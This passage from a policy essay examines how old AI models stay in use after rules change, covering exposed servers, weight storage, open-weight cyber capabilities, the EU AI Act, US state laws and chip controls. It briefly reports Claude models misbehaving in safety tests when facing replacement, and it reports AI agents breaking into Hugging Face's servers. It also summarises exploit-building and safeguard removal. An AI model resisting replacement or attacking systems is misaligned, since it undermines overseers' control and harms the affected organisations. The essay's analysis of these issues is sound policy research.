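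For each of the five fixes, between 882 and 1,796 new addresses also appeared with a version that lacked it. Some may have been old servers with new addresses, but anyone can also install an old version of the software today, just as they can start running old model weights. The number of running copies of a legacy model can therefore rise years after a standard takes effect. The number of legacy cars, by contrast, can only fall unless a country imports more, because nobody builds new cars to a 2015 design.

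### Do decoy servers distort these figures?

To study attacks, security researchers set up decoys that imitate vulnerable servers. Xu and colleagues cite earlier work that used decoys to observe attacks on language-model servers. Neither Ollama study mentions removing decoys from its data. A decoy may run continuously for months and keep reporting the same old version, so even a modest number of them could make old software seem to stay in use longer than it does.

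Some of the exposed servers may be decoys. Version 0.1.33 would be a natural choice for one because it has a well-known flaw that lets attackers take control of a server. By January 2026, about 6,400 servers a day, roughly two in five of all those exposed, listed a 271-megabyte model called smollm2:135m. It is surprising to find this model on so many servers because it is much less capable than the other common ones.

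There are innocent explanations too. Many people may have copied the same installation instructions or chosen the smallest model for a quick test. Strangers can also install a model on an exposed server. Xu and colleagues think some owners set up a common model and leave the server alone.

Decoys probably don't explain the low rate of updates. If half of the servers without a fix were decoys that never updated, the highest rate among the real servers would be 5.8% instead of 2.9%. Decoys could have a larger effect on the ranking of versions, because 0.1.33 led the next most common version by less than one percentage point.

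Even with every decoy removed, exposed servers wouldn't be a representative sample of private use. The scans miss computers behind firewalls, other programs for running models, and servers that use a different port (a numbered channel for network connections). People who leave a server open to strangers may also be less likely than others to update it. But a hospital that runs a model on an isolated network might keep it even longer. SentinelLABS found mostly small models that run on ordinary hardware, so its results are weak evidence about the largest open-weight models.

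The findings about servers are consistent with those about scientists. Trišović counts papers, and a researcher usually chooses a model for each new project, whereas the scans count installations that nobody has removed. A model can lose most of its new users within two years while thousands of existing copies keep running.

### Weights that developers keep

A developer can retire a hosted model without deleting its weights. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it has publicly released for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons were that some users value particular models, that researchers can learn from comparing old models with new ones, that some Claude models had misbehaved in safety tests when they faced replacement, and that models might have interests that matter morally.

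Keeping the weights also has practical uses. OpenAI used a stored copy to undo its faulty GPT-4o update. Trišović points out that scientists can repeat a study with an open-weight model for as long as they have the file, but can't do so with a closed model once the company retires it. If the company has kept the weights, it can restore access.

Stored weights could return to use if the developer brings the model back, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, or if someone steals them. Bengio and colleagues warn that a thief could remove the safeguards from a stolen model and wouldn't face the legal and commercial pressures that restrain the developer. They knew of no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025. But they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand the most capable attackers, and they expect some of the necessary security improvements to take years.

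A small yearly risk of theft adds up over time. If the chance of theft were 1% a year, a company that kept a model for 30 years would have a 26% chance of having it stolen. If the company stored many models together, one break-in could expose them all. A retired model should be easier to protect than one in service, because the company can encrypt it, keep it offline and give very few employees access. That protection is weaker if the company wants to be able to restore the model quickly.

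Stealing an old model may also become less worthwhile as better ones are released for download. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the best open-weight models are less than a year behind the best closed ones on prominent tests. A thief who took a three-year-old closed model might therefore get something less capable than a model anyone could download for free, unless the stolen one was unusually good at a particular task.

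## Does an old AI model become more or less dangerous over time?

Model weights don't wear out the way a car's brakes do, so a model becomes more or less dangerous only when its circumstances change. Cheaper computing, better tools and further training make it more dangerous, while fixes to the software it could attack make it less so. Newer models can also make an old one irrelevant to anyone who wants help with a crime.

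### Cheaper computing, better tools and further training

Cheaper computing lets more people run a model, and lets each person run it more often. Hardware costs fall by about 30% a year, according to figures from Stanford University's 2025 AI Index cited in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026). At that rate, a job that costs $100 on a given model would cost about $34 three years later.

Gomes also cites a much larger figure from the same source. Between November 2022 and October 2024, the cost of running a system as good as GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold. Cheaper hardware alone would only have halved the cost in that time. Much of the rest of the drop probably came from newer, smaller models that did the same work with less computing, which wouldn't have helped someone who kept the old weights.

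More recent tests show the same pattern. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute compared Anthropic's Opus 4.5 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model that came out five months later and performed about as well on short cybersecurity tasks. On tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro cost $0.28. These are list prices, which include any profit the provider makes. Even so, someone misusing a model would save far more by switching to a newer one than by waiting for hardware to get cheaper.

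The same weights can also do more with better tools or more time. Z.AI says its GLM-5.3 model completed 105 tasks in a test of attack development when it had two hours, and 130 (24% more) when it had six, according to CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*. The effect of better tools is harder to measure because developers often improve the tools and the model together. The Chinese security company 360 claims to have matched a leading closed model by combining AI models with security data and automated tools, but nobody has independently verified this.

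Further training can make a much bigger difference. Z.AI built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2, released about two months earlier, and changed only the later stages of training. My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows* gives the company's own scores for both models.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding and confirming software flaws) | 77.2% | 84.5% |
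| ExploitBench (turning flaws into working attacks) | 24.4% | 54.4% |
| ExploitGym (attack tasks completed in two hours) | 29 | 105 |
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 (operating a computer by typed commands) | 4.6 | 28.3 |

Few people could repeat this, because Z.AI has far more computing power and expertise than a typical user. But the result means that tests of an open-weight model at release may greatly understate what others can later make from it. Bengio and colleagues note that improvements in AI increasingly come from this kind of later training.

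Users can also remove the safeguards from open weights, and the developer has no way to put them back.

### Repairs and better defences

A model that finds flaws in software becomes less useful to attackers as developers fix those flaws. In early 2026, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 helped Mozilla fix 22 security bugs in its Firefox browser. Mozilla then got early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that Anthropic gave only to selected organisations. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that work with this model led to fixes for 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150. Anyone attacking the repaired browser with a model like Opus 4.6 now has fewer flaws to find, although the model hasn't changed.

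*AI can turn security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six Firefox releases, at a cost of about $1,000 each, using security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. Each attack also relied on a flaw that nobody had made public, according to a Russian news report, *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026). The same approach failed against Google's Chrome, even after the researchers had spent about $100,000. The danger from the same model can therefore differ greatly between two products that do the same job.

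A fix protects only the people who install it. It can put everyone else in more danger for a while, because attackers can study the published change to learn what was wrong. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could build eight working attacks from 18 recent Firefox fixes. Thomas reports in *Firefox* that Mozilla now plans to stagger some of its fixes so that attackers can't easily combine them.

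The danger from an old model therefore depends partly on how long old software stays in use. Some organisations leave known flaws open for more than a year, according to the Verizon figures. A medical device that nobody updates for 20 years could be vulnerable to a model from 2026 for all of that time.

### Why the newest open model may matter most

Criminals who want the most capable model have little reason to choose an old one. Hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how to misuse GLM-5.2 in the same month Z.AI released it, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Deleting every copy of an older, weaker model would not hinder criminals who want the most capable one.

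The newest open-weight model's capabilities depend on how far it trails the best closed models. In May 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had been four months behind on average since January, using an index that combines the results of many tests. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, scores about 152 on this index, slightly above the 150 of OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out eight months earlier. The May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, another open-weight model, scores 142. Open-weight models therefore gained about 10 points in 11 months, more than the eight points that separated them from the best closed models.

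AISI's July 2026 study measured the gap only in cybersecurity. Models had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks and also attacked simulated company networks. GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier on the short tasks. On a 32-step network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI had found a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has few such networks and none includes defenders who respond to an attack.

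It's unclear whether the gap has continued to shrink. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, evaluated GLM-5.3 with different cybersecurity tests from AISI's, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Another open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, beat GLM-5.2 in a joint test by AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, but The Decoder reports that it was still far behind the leading American models.

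The gap also depends on when it is measured. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after a closed model had reached the same score on a general index. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had appeared, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). Public tests may also understate the gap by making open-weight models look too good. A comparison with private tests in *How far behind are open models* suggests that they understate it by almost a factor of two, so Epoch AI's figure of four months could be nearly eight.

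By any of these figures, the best open-weight model is less than a year behind the best closed one. A misuser therefore gets most of the benefit of AI progress without keeping any old weights. But newer models matter less if an old one is already good enough for the purpose. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) say in an update to the *International AI Safety Report* that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. People can keep using old models for this even after more capable ones are released.

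Old models may also be attractive because they run on cheap computers. This advantage tends to be temporary, because small models improve too. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from no more than a year earlier.

Old copies matter more if new open-weight models become safer. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that removing dangerous material from a model's training data prevents misuse more robustly than trying to suppress the knowledge afterwards. Suppose misusers always choose the most dangerous model they can get, an old model has a hazard of 6, and the next one would have a hazard of 10 without a standard or 3 with it. Under the standard, misusers keep using the old model, so the hazard they can reach is 6 instead of 10. The standard achieves four-sevenths of its possible effect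 until the old model becomes less dangerous or harder to get.

### When one user is enough

Some harms, such as those from AI-written scams, add up with use. Bengio and colleagues say that this kind of crime is well documented but that there is little systematic data on how common it is. If a model produces 90% fewer scam messages and each one does as much harm as before, the harm from that model's scams falls by 90%. Total harm falls by less, or not at all, if the scammers have switched to another model.

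Other harm needs only one capable user, such as a single person who uses a model to help cause a disaster. Suppose n people hold a copy, and each has an independent chance q of causing the disaster within a certain period. The chance that nobody does is (1 − q) multiplied by itself n times, so the chance that at least one person does is

Risk = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

The table shows what happens as people delete their copies.

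| People with a copy | Risk if q is 1 in 1,000 | Risk if q is 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.01% |

In the middle column, the number of holders falls by 90%, but the risk falls only from near certainty to 63%. The expected number of holders who would cause the disaster starts at ten (10,000 × 0.001), so one remains on average after 90% of the copies are gone. In the last column, the expected number starts far below one, and a 90% fall in copies cuts the risk by about 90%. How much removing copies helps therefore depends on q, which nobody knows for the most serious kinds of misuse.

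The calculation also assumes that dangerous holders are as likely as anyone else to delete their copies. If all the risk instead comes from ten determined people, each with a 20% chance of causing the disaster, the combined risk is 89%. That falls to about 18% if nine-tenths of all holders delete their copies at random, but stays at 89% if all ten keep theirs, however many other people delete the model.

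The chance q can change too. A fall from 10,000 holders to 1,000 would achieve almost nothing if cheaper computing and further training raised q from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 at the same time. But the holders' chances aren't independent. If there is a 50% chance that the model can't help cause the disaster, its contribution to the risk can't exceed 50%, even if millions of people have it.

### How much danger does one more model add?

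Marginal risk is the harm a model makes possible beyond what people could already do with other tools. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) notes that this risk is hard to estimate because researchers often can't agree on what to compare the model with.

Before publishing the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tested whether the model had practical knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. According to Zhang, it scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and other leading open-weight models scored about as well. The release seems to have added little risk beyond that of the other open-weight models, but it would have added much more if nobody else had published such a model.

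Supporters of open weights can fairly argue that a single developer should compare a release with the models already available. If one of those is equally capable, withholding the new model takes useful software from honest users and hardly affects criminals. Critics can reply that this reasoning justifies every release in a long series. If ten releases each raise the danger by 5%, each increase looks minor, but together they raise it by 63%. The comparison with existing models makes sense for one company's decision but is a poor basis for a rule that covers all developers, because such a rule could prevent the whole series.

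Another argument against restrictions, from Gomes, is that people who can't get open-weight models legally may turn to smuggled hardware, informal channels or foreign providers, where there is less oversight. Someone with permission to fine-tune a closed model may also be able to weaken its safeguards. But the provider of a closed model can still watch for misuse and respond, which nobody can do when a model runs on someone else's computer. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic found and banned accounts that had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development.

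The AI researcher Nathan Lambert proposed a test of how much danger open weights add. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, the podcast host Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals got hold of it. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) recalls arguing that GLM-5.3 had reached the same level as Mythos Preview and that little had visibly changed a month after Z.AI published its weights. He expected open weights to speed up an existing trend in cyberattacks rather than cause a sudden jump.

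The two models were plausibly similar. Z.AI reports 54.4% for GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, and Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* reproduces a post that gives 57.2% for Mythos Preview, though the two scores come from different testers. But a month was too short to settle the question. In October, there was a wave of disclosures of critical software flaws that people called "Black October", along with more reports of hacking. Lambert now says he largely stands by his argument but is nervous about it, and doubts that "fine" was the right word for what is coming.

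Black October doesn't prove Lambert's critics right either. Disclosures can increase because defenders are finding and fixing more flaws, and attackers may have used closed models. He also points out that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. In the Firefox experiment, for example, an attacker would still have had to get people to visit a malicious website. To measure marginal risk, investigators would need to know which attacks used open-weight models and whether the attackers could have managed without them.

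### Does the gap give defenders enough time?

AISI describes the gap between closed and open-weight models as preparation time. Defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix flaws before criminals get similar abilities without the safeguards. Mozilla's 271 fixes are a good example of this.

The post reproduced by Mediafax describes a paper on 13 large American firms that received Mythos Preview in April. These firms disclosed about 120% more flaws than 267 Chinese technology firms that had no access, but only about 40% more than 26 large firms outside China. Anthropic chose the 13 firms, so they may have been better prepared than others, and the paper counts flaws disclosed rather than attacks prevented.

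The programmer's blog post *a year to fix security* argues that AI has made it quick to find and repair software flaws, but that getting the repairs installed is still hard. Z.AI reports finding 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, but only 53 of the vulnerabilities were public when it announced GLM-5.3. Developers may already have been fixing many of the rest in private, but thousands of repairs take time to write, test and deliver.

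Suppose defenders get five months' warning and need two months to find a flaw and write a fix. That leaves about 90 days for installation. At the pace Verizon reported, more than half of organisations would be protected by then, but a substantial minority would not. Hospitals are likely to be in that minority. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the safety advocate Papadatos says that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't.

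Supporters of open weights reply that giving selected firms a head start leaves everyone else waiting. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, signed a letter in July 2026 saying that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. For example, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, the safeguards on leading closed models blocked the company's attempts to analyse the attack, so it used open-weight models instead. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that defences which stop one attack can help to stop millions more.

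Hugging Face's experience shows that safeguards can obstruct defenders, but that doesn't mean everyone should get the weights. Providers could also give verified defenders access to less restricted hosted models, as Anthropic did with Mythos. That would preserve the head start, but small organisations might struggle to get approval, and anyone who relied on the service could lose access later.

A delay also helps less where defences take longer to build. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other fields from its cybersecurity results. A software company can send out a fix in days, but developing a vaccine and producing enough for a whole population usually takes much longer than the four to seven months AISI measured.

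## Do AI rules reach models and chips already in circulation?

The European Union's AI Act sets a compliance deadline for some older models, but exempts many older systems until someone changes their design. American state laws apply mainly to the companies that develop the largest models. None of these laws can erase copies of a model that people have already downloaded. A rule for new AI chips could cover most of the world's AI computing power within two years, because the stock of chips is growing quickly.

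### What the EU requires of older models

The AI Act became law in 2024, and its duties begin in stages. In July 2026, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed several of them. Article 111 of the Act covers models and systems that were already on the market when a duty began. The table is based on the current text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 111*.

| Already on the EU market | Cut-off date | What the Act requires |
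|---|---|---|
| General-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | Compliance by 2 August 2027 |
| Systems that generate text, images, audio or video | 2 August 2026 | Output marked as AI-generated by 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk systems for listed uses, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 | Nothing until the design changes significantly |
| High-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 | Nothing until the design changes significantly |
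| High-risk systems intended for public authorities | The relevant date above | Compliance by 2 August 2030 |
| AI components of large EU border and police databases | 2 August 2027 | Compliance by 31 December 2030 |

A general-purpose model, such as those behind ChatGPT, can do many different tasks. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider of such a model must document how it works, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the Commission's guidelines, adds that providers of older models don't have to retrain them or make them unlearn material if that isn't feasible. If information about an old model is missing, the provider must disclose and justify the gap.

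This paperwork does little by itself to make an old model less dangerous. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the weights from theft. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, which people have been downloading since its release in 2024, took about 3.8 × 10²⁵, so Meta has until August 2027 to meet these stricter duties for it.

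OpenAI plans to shut down many of its older hosted models, including GPT-4o, before the deadline, so the deadline will matter most for models that stay in use longer, especially open-weight ones. But if an open-weight model has no systemic risk and a free and open-source licence, its provider needs only the copyright policy and the training summary.

The rules also don't cover most derivative models. The Commission treats someone who modifies a model as its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Gomes points out that removing a model's safeguards takes a negligible fraction of that.

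### When must an existing high-risk system comply?

The Omnibus moved the cut-off for high-risk systems from August 2026 to the two later dates in the table. Systems that reach the market in those extra 16 or 24 months can therefore stay there without meeting the new requirements.

The exemption covers a whole design, including copies not yet sold. According to the recitals (explanatory notes) in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a provider that has lawfully put one unit on the market before the cut-off can go on selling others of the same type and model without new certification. Under a similar rule for cars, a manufacturer could keep building an old model without airbags for as long as people bought it. The number of legacy systems can therefore rise after the standard takes effect. Providers also have a reason to get a first unit onto the market before the cut-off,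 much as shipowners hurried to have keels laid before theirs.

Article 111 doesn't define a significant change, but Recital 177 of the original Act equates it with a "substantial modification". The Act defines that as a change the provider didn't plan for in the system's first conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the requirements. The change must also affect the system's compliance or alter its intended purpose. This definition is hard to apply to legacy systems because they may never have had such an assessment.

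A routine security fix probably wouldn't bring an older system under the Act. Adapting a tool for ranking job applicants so that it also recommends which employees to dismiss probably would, because that changes the tool's purpose. Replacing the AI model inside a product is harder to classify. If that also brings a system under the Act, many legacy systems could be covered within a year or two, because their providers will have to switch models as hosted ones are routinely retired. A company could avoid this by running an open-weight model on its own computers and never replacing it, as some power plant owners avoided major modifications to keep their exemptions.

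The Act's bans apply to systems of any age. From 2 December 2026 they cover systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people who haven't consented. The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) bans using a system for this purpose as well as selling one, so a business using an image generator from 2022 can't cite its age as a defence. The Act doesn't apply to private, non-professional users, although they may be breaking criminal law.

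### What can the Commission achieve by withdrawing a model?

*Article 93* of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. The Commission has been able to use this power since August 2026. If a provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Withdrawing a hosted model could end its use in the EU within a day. The provider of an open-weight model can only delete its own download page and stop running the model for customers. That may achieve little, as the continued downloads of Stable Diffusion 1.5 show.

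Withdrawing a model can still reduce exposure. Suppose half of a model's use goes through the developer's own service, 30% goes through other hosting companies and 20% happens on private computers. If only the developer stops offering the model, use falls by at most half, and by less if customers move to another host. If every hosting company also stops, use falls by up to 80%. The remaining 20% may include use by the people most determined to misuse the model.

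### Two American state laws

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Both cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The largest Llama 3.1 model was trained with too few operations to be covered by either state law, although it is well above the EU's threshold. The main duties in both state laws apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

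Some duties under SB 53 apply to a developer in general, and others apply only when it releases a model. A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework for its frontier models, which can include models it released before 2026. It must also publish a report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one, but it doesn't have to publish one for a 2025 model it leaves unchanged.

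A third duty, which continues while people use the model, requires the developer to report critical safety incidents to the state. SB 53 normally gives the developer 15 days after discovering an incident, and the RAISE Act gives 72 hours. Reporting works best for hosted models, because a developer may never learn how people use downloaded copies. Neither law requires developers to recall old models or imposes duties on people who only run them.

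The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have banned large developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The ban applied to deployment by the developer, so people who already had the model's weights could have kept using them. The final version of the act dropped the ban. Zhang finds that government rules on the gravest kinds of AI misuse have so far mostly required transparency rather than particular safeguards.

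### Before release: testing and staged access

A rule that prevents a dangerous model's release has no lag, because there are no copies to track down. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that the EU's voluntary code of practice encourages developers of open-weight models to concentrate on safeguards before release, since they can't easily monitor misuse afterwards.

Zhang quotes the AI researcher David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. That same month, Anthropic said it couldn't confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help a state programme with moderate resources to develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic can tighten access to that model if new evidence appears, whereas a developer that publishes a model's weights has to decide whether to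 release them using only the evidence available at the time.

Developers can gain time by releasing a model in stages. OpenAI published a smaller version of its early language model GPT-2 before the full one (Björkegren 2026, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*). Giving model weights only to approved users is riskier. After someone leaked the first LLaMA model in March 2023, Meta tried to get copies taken down, but that July it published the next version for anyone to download.

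EU rules make it hard for developers to limit a model to approved users and keep its open-source status. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines let developers verify users' identities as long as they don't discriminate unfairly, for example by country. But the licence must let users pass the model on. A developer that wants the open-source exemptions can therefore check who downloads the model from it, but not who receives a copy from those users.

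### Does filtering the training data work?

Filtering removes dangerous material before training, whereas unlearning tries to suppress the knowledge afterwards. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that users can reverse unlearning by training the model on fewer than 100 examples.

Filtering training data appears to be much harder to undo than safeguards added after training. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters after removing text relevant to biological weapons from the training data. They then tried to teach the models the missing knowledge by training them further on relevant text. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, far longer than models with safeguards added afterwards. Filtering didn't noticeably worsen performance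 on unrelated tasks, and it added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

This evidence is limited because the models were small compared with today's best, and the researchers used test questions to measure knowledge but didn't test whether someone could make a weapon. A filtered model could still use dangerous information if the user supplied it in the prompt, for instance through a connected search tool. Bengio and colleagues add that developers can't be sure they have found every harmful passage in a huge dataset.

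Filtering can't change models that already exist, and it also works better against some dangers than others. Most customers don't need a model that knows how to make a pathogen more dangerous, so a developer loses little by leaving that knowledge out. But the programming skills that help an attacker break into a computer are much the same as those that customers pay for. Bengio and colleagues report that filtering may also be less effective against simple problems, such as offensive text, than against complex ones, such as help with weapons.

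### Should governments restrict open release?

Özcan and colleagues propose that developers publish weights only when there is credible evidence that they can manage the risks. Their main argument is that publication can't be undone. They also note that one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release, because there is no common standard.

Waiting a year to publish a safe model deprives the public of a year of its benefits, but the harm from publishing a dangerous one can last as long as people keep the weights. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model is dangerous and would cause serious harm in each of the next ten years, and that another year of testing would reveal this. The expected harm from publishing now is half of one year's harm (5% × 10), so waiting is worthwhile if a year's harm would be more than twice as large as a year's benefits. The case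 for waiting is much weaker if the tests would probably miss the danger.

Restricting open weights also has drawbacks. Björkegren cites two studies that found open-weight models cost 70 to 90% less to use than closed ones of similar ability. Gomes is most concerned about countries that can't train their own models. Researchers he cites found that only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and only 30 of those offer the graphics chips commonly used for AI. Organisations elsewhere can download a small model and adapt it to local needs without sending their data abroad. A restriction would leave them more dependent on a few foreign companies.

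Gomes's best evidence that restrictions push people towards suppliers with less oversight is a chip-smuggling case. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in under a year, despite export controls. The case shows that people evade controls on AI hardware, but not that they do so often enough to defeat the controls' purpose. A model's weights are much easier to copy than a chip, so a rule that applies after the weights are published would be easier to evade, which is also a reason to act before publication.

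He also cites a study in which researchers used OpenAI's own fine-tuning service to weaken the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, with ten examples and for less than $0.20. But OpenAI can block such fine-tuning or ban the customer.

Restricting a model does little once other models match it, so the case for restriction is strongest for the first open-weight model with a new and very dangerous ability. A government that wants to restrict such models therefore needs to decide in advance which abilities would justify it. Zhang notes that British and American government bodies have recognised restriction as one of the strongest safeguards, but that there is still no clear procedure for applying it.

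### After release: hosts, cloud companies and products

Regulators can make an old model harder to obtain and use even if they can't find private copies. Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, according to Gomes. To remove a model effectively, the site would also have to find renamed and altered copies, and users could still move to another site, as they did when Civitai banned models of real people.

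Cloud companies have more control, because they can cut off a customer who is already running a model. They can see who rents their chips and how heavily the chips run, but they may not know which model a customer has installed. Inspecting customers' files would help them enforce a ban, but it would reduce customers' privacy. People can also run smaller models at home with programs such as Ollama, without using a cloud company.

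Licences give developers another way to object to misuse. The Commission's guidelines allow open-source licences to prohibit uses that would seriously endanger public safety, but someone still has to discover a violation and take the user to court. Özcan and colleagues mention reports that people in China used Meta's models for military purposes, although Meta's licence prohibited this.

Products are easier to regulate because a business has to sell them openly. A regulator can require a medical device or hiring tool to meet a standard whatever model is inside it. The Omnibus strengthened the EU's powers over products whose maker also developed the model, so the Commission's AI Office can inspect premises, order changes and impose daily penalties. Regulators could get an unsafe old model removed from a popular product long before people stop sharing its weights.

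Liability can also encourage companies to replace old models. Gomes notes that companies deploying a modified model can be liable for harm under the EU's new product liability directive. But the directive applies only to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, so it too leaves older products under the previous rules.

### How soon would a rule for new chips take effect?

Chips are harder to copy than weights, and they are eventually retired. Gomes describes proposals to build safety features into chips, such as hardware that verifies what a chip is running and limits large jobs it can't verify. If governments required such a feature on every new AI chip, the time it took to spread through the chips in use would depend on how fast the stock grows and how long chips last.

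In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the world's AI computing power had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling every seven months. How long chips stay in use is less certain. Large cloud companies generally spread the cost of their servers over five or six years, but that is an accounting estimate. Microsoft rented out Nvidia's V100 chip until September 2025, about eight years after the chip launched.

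Some chips fail much sooner. While training Llama 3 on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, Meta recorded about 220 interruptions from faulty chips or their memory in 54 days. If each interruption had permanently disabled a chip, about 9% of the chips would have failed in a year at that rate. Some of the faulty chips were probably repairable, so the true rate of loss was lower.

If the stock doubles every d months and no old chip leaves service, the old chips' share of computing power after t months is

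Old share = 2^(−t/d)

The share therefore falls to half after one doubling, which takes seven months at the present rate, and to a tenth after 3.3 doublings, or 23 months. The table also accounts for chips being retired, assuming that every chip lasts exactly six years and that the stock had doubled every seven months until the rule took effect.

| Growth in computing power after the rule | Feature covers half | Feature covers 90% |
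|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 7 months | 7 months | 1 year 11 months |
| Doubles every 10 months | 10 months | 2 years 9 months |
| Doubles every 2 years | 2 years | 5 years 2 months |
| Stops growing | 5 years 5 months | 5 years 11 months |

At the present rate of growth, the service life of chips has little effect on how quickly the feature spreads. If chips lasted only three years, the feature would cover 90% of computing power about two months sooner. But if growth stopped, the lag would be longer than in a fleet with an even spread of ages, because most chips would be nearly new. Half of the computing power would be less than seven months old and would stay in service for more than five years.

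These figures assume that every new chip has the feature. If a tenth of new computing power came from manufacturers outside the rule, coverage could never exceed 90%. Buyers who disliked the feature might also stock up on chips before the deadline.

### What could the older chips still run?

At the present rate of growth, chips already in use when a rule begins would make up only a tenth of AI computing power after 23 months. But more than 99% of them would still be in service, and together they would have almost as much computing power as all the world's AI chips had on the day the rule began.

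A small fraction of the chips already in circulation would be enough to train a powerful model. An H100 running at about 40% of its top speed does roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so 10,000 of them would reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in about a month. Epoch AI put the world's total at the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s around the end of 2025, so 10,000 is less than 0.1% of it. If the smuggled chips cost roughly $30,000 each, there would have been about 5,000 of them, enough to do the same training in two months.

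Running a finished model takes far less hardware than training one. OpenAI designed gpt-oss-120b to fit on one chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, and Nvidia has sold such chips since 2020. Larger models need several linked chips. Old chips use more electricity for the same work, so commercial services have good reason to replace them, but someone who only needs occasional answers from an old model can ignore the extra cost. Many smaller models run on ordinary home computers, which a rule for data-centre chips wouldn't cover.
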